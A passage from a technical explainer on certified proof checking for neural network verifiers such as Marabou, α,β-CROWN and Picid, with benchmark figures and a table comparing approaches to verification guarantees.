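Marabou's original checker is a C++ program, which can have its own bugs and rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant with exact arithmetic (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2025). They proved that if the new checker accepts a proof that a problem has no solution, the problem has none.

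This theorem is also a claim about all networks, since it holds for every set of equations, bounds and ReLU constraints and every proof tree, of any size. But it covers only the checker, so it doesn't rule out mistakes in turning a network file into equations. The proof is by induction on the tree of cases. It uses Farkas' lemma where a branch ends, and at each split it uses the fact that every solution falls into at least one of the two cases.

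Desmartin and colleagues tested the Imandra checker on 456 proofs from two sets of problems, with networks of 137 and 32 ReLUs respectively, and it accepted all of them. For the two sets, Marabou took an average of 5.4 and 5.6 seconds to solve a problem, and the Imandra checker took an average of 24.6 and 26.7 seconds to check the proof. The C++ checker took at most 0.03 seconds on average. They left out 50 proofs of 5 MB or more. They also switched off a Marabou technique that is important for larger networks, because they had not yet proved the corresponding part of the Imandra checker sound.

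Proofs can get very large. A violation always has a short proof, but Isac, Barrett and colleagues point out that if every true property had one too, NP would equal coNP, which is unproven and may well be false. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary steps from proofs, which made them 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%.

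### Shorter proofs and a bigger checker

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer use a proof format that leaves out the multipliers and lists only the cases, so the proof above would shrink to three lines. The checker rebuilds the equations for each case from the network file and uses Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, to confirm that they have no solution.

This makes it easy to add proofs to different verifiers, and they did so for α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. It also moves work into the checker, because a case can leave many ReLUs undecided, and Gurobi then has to search through their combinations. A proof with a single case would leave the whole problem to the checker.

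Duong and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on 400 problems with 16 networks, the largest with 1.7 million parameters. Their checker certified 93.7% of one verifier's proofs and 99.4% of the other's. On 54 problems that Marabou had solved, their slowest check took 38 seconds, compared with 785 seconds for Marabou's own checker. Their slides list a mean of 4 seconds and a median of 204 for Marabou's checker, which is impossible, so the mean and median columns are probably swapped. If so, the mean was 9 seconds for their checker and 204 for Marabou's, which fits the reported speedup of more than 20 times.

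The checker has about 800 lines of Python, but its answers also depend on Gurobi, a large solver that uses floating-point arithmetic. The submitted version of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* gives a pen-and-paper argument that the algorithm is correct if the solver is. It also reports an examination of the code with a symbolic execution tool, which explored paths only up to a certain depth.

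### What a proof of one run catches

A proof of each run would expose the bug in the previous section's tensor program, which multiplies along the wrong axis and reports an upper bound of 2 for x3 + 3·x4. The true maximum is 6, so no multipliers lead to a contradiction, and the verifier could not produce a valid proof of its answer. If a search skips a case, the checker finds that the cases don't cover everything. The checker catches these errors whether they come from a coding error, a wrong formula or rounding.

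Picid (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a solver for true-or-false formulas and writes its proofs in a standard format that several existing checkers can read. More than 99.9% of its proofs passed the check. Picid gave one wrong answer, and the proof mechanism identified the steps where the error could have started. When Marabou's own test of the multipliers for a step fails, Picid marks the step as unproved, so users can see which part of the argument is missing.

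An accepted proof covers one network and one property. Suppose retraining changes the first weight in the example, so that x3 = 1.6·x1 + x2. Adding the same equations now gives x7 − 2.6·x1 = 0, and the bounds only imply that the left side is at least −0.1, so there is no contradiction. The property is now false, because x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 make x7 equal to 2.6. Even if the property still held, showing that would have required a new check. Certifying 10,000 images takes 10,000 proofs, since each image has its own input set.

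These proofs also work best for ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions. Marabou produces no proofs for smooth functions, which it handles by approximation. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2025) proposes two proofs per run for verifiers that simplify the network first. The first shows that the simplified network has the property, and the second shows that the simplification is sound for the original network. The second proof is similar to what ProveSound proves about a certifier's rules, but it covers only a single network.

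The table compares the approaches. "Proof per run" covers both Marabou's proofs and the format of Duong and colleagues.

| | Symbolic network (ProveSound) | Dafny certifier | TorchLean | Proof per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim covers | all networks within the width bounds, for one specification | all fully connected ReLU networks without biases, for one program | all graphs of supported operations, for its interval bounds | one network and one property |
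| People supply | the specification, and invariants for `traverse` | the program, its conditions, invariants and lemmas | definitions and a proof for each operation | a verifier that writes proofs, and a checker |
| Users trust | ProveSound and its hand proof, Z3, and the translation into running code | Dafny, its solver and compiler, and the axioms | Lean's kernel and the definitions; for fast runs, also floating-point arithmetic and import scripts | the checker, the translation of the network into equations and, for Duong and colleagues, Gurobi |
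| Limits | number of inputs and terms; operations that Z3 can decide | ReLU only; no limit on width or depth | whole-network theorems for intervals only; no limit on width or depth | proof size and checking time; mostly piecewise-linear functions |
| Rounding in the deployed network | not covered | not covered | modelled, but the link to hardware is an assumption | not covered |
| Work for each new network | none | compute the Lipschitz bounds | compute bounds or replay a certificate | a new proof and a new check for every property |
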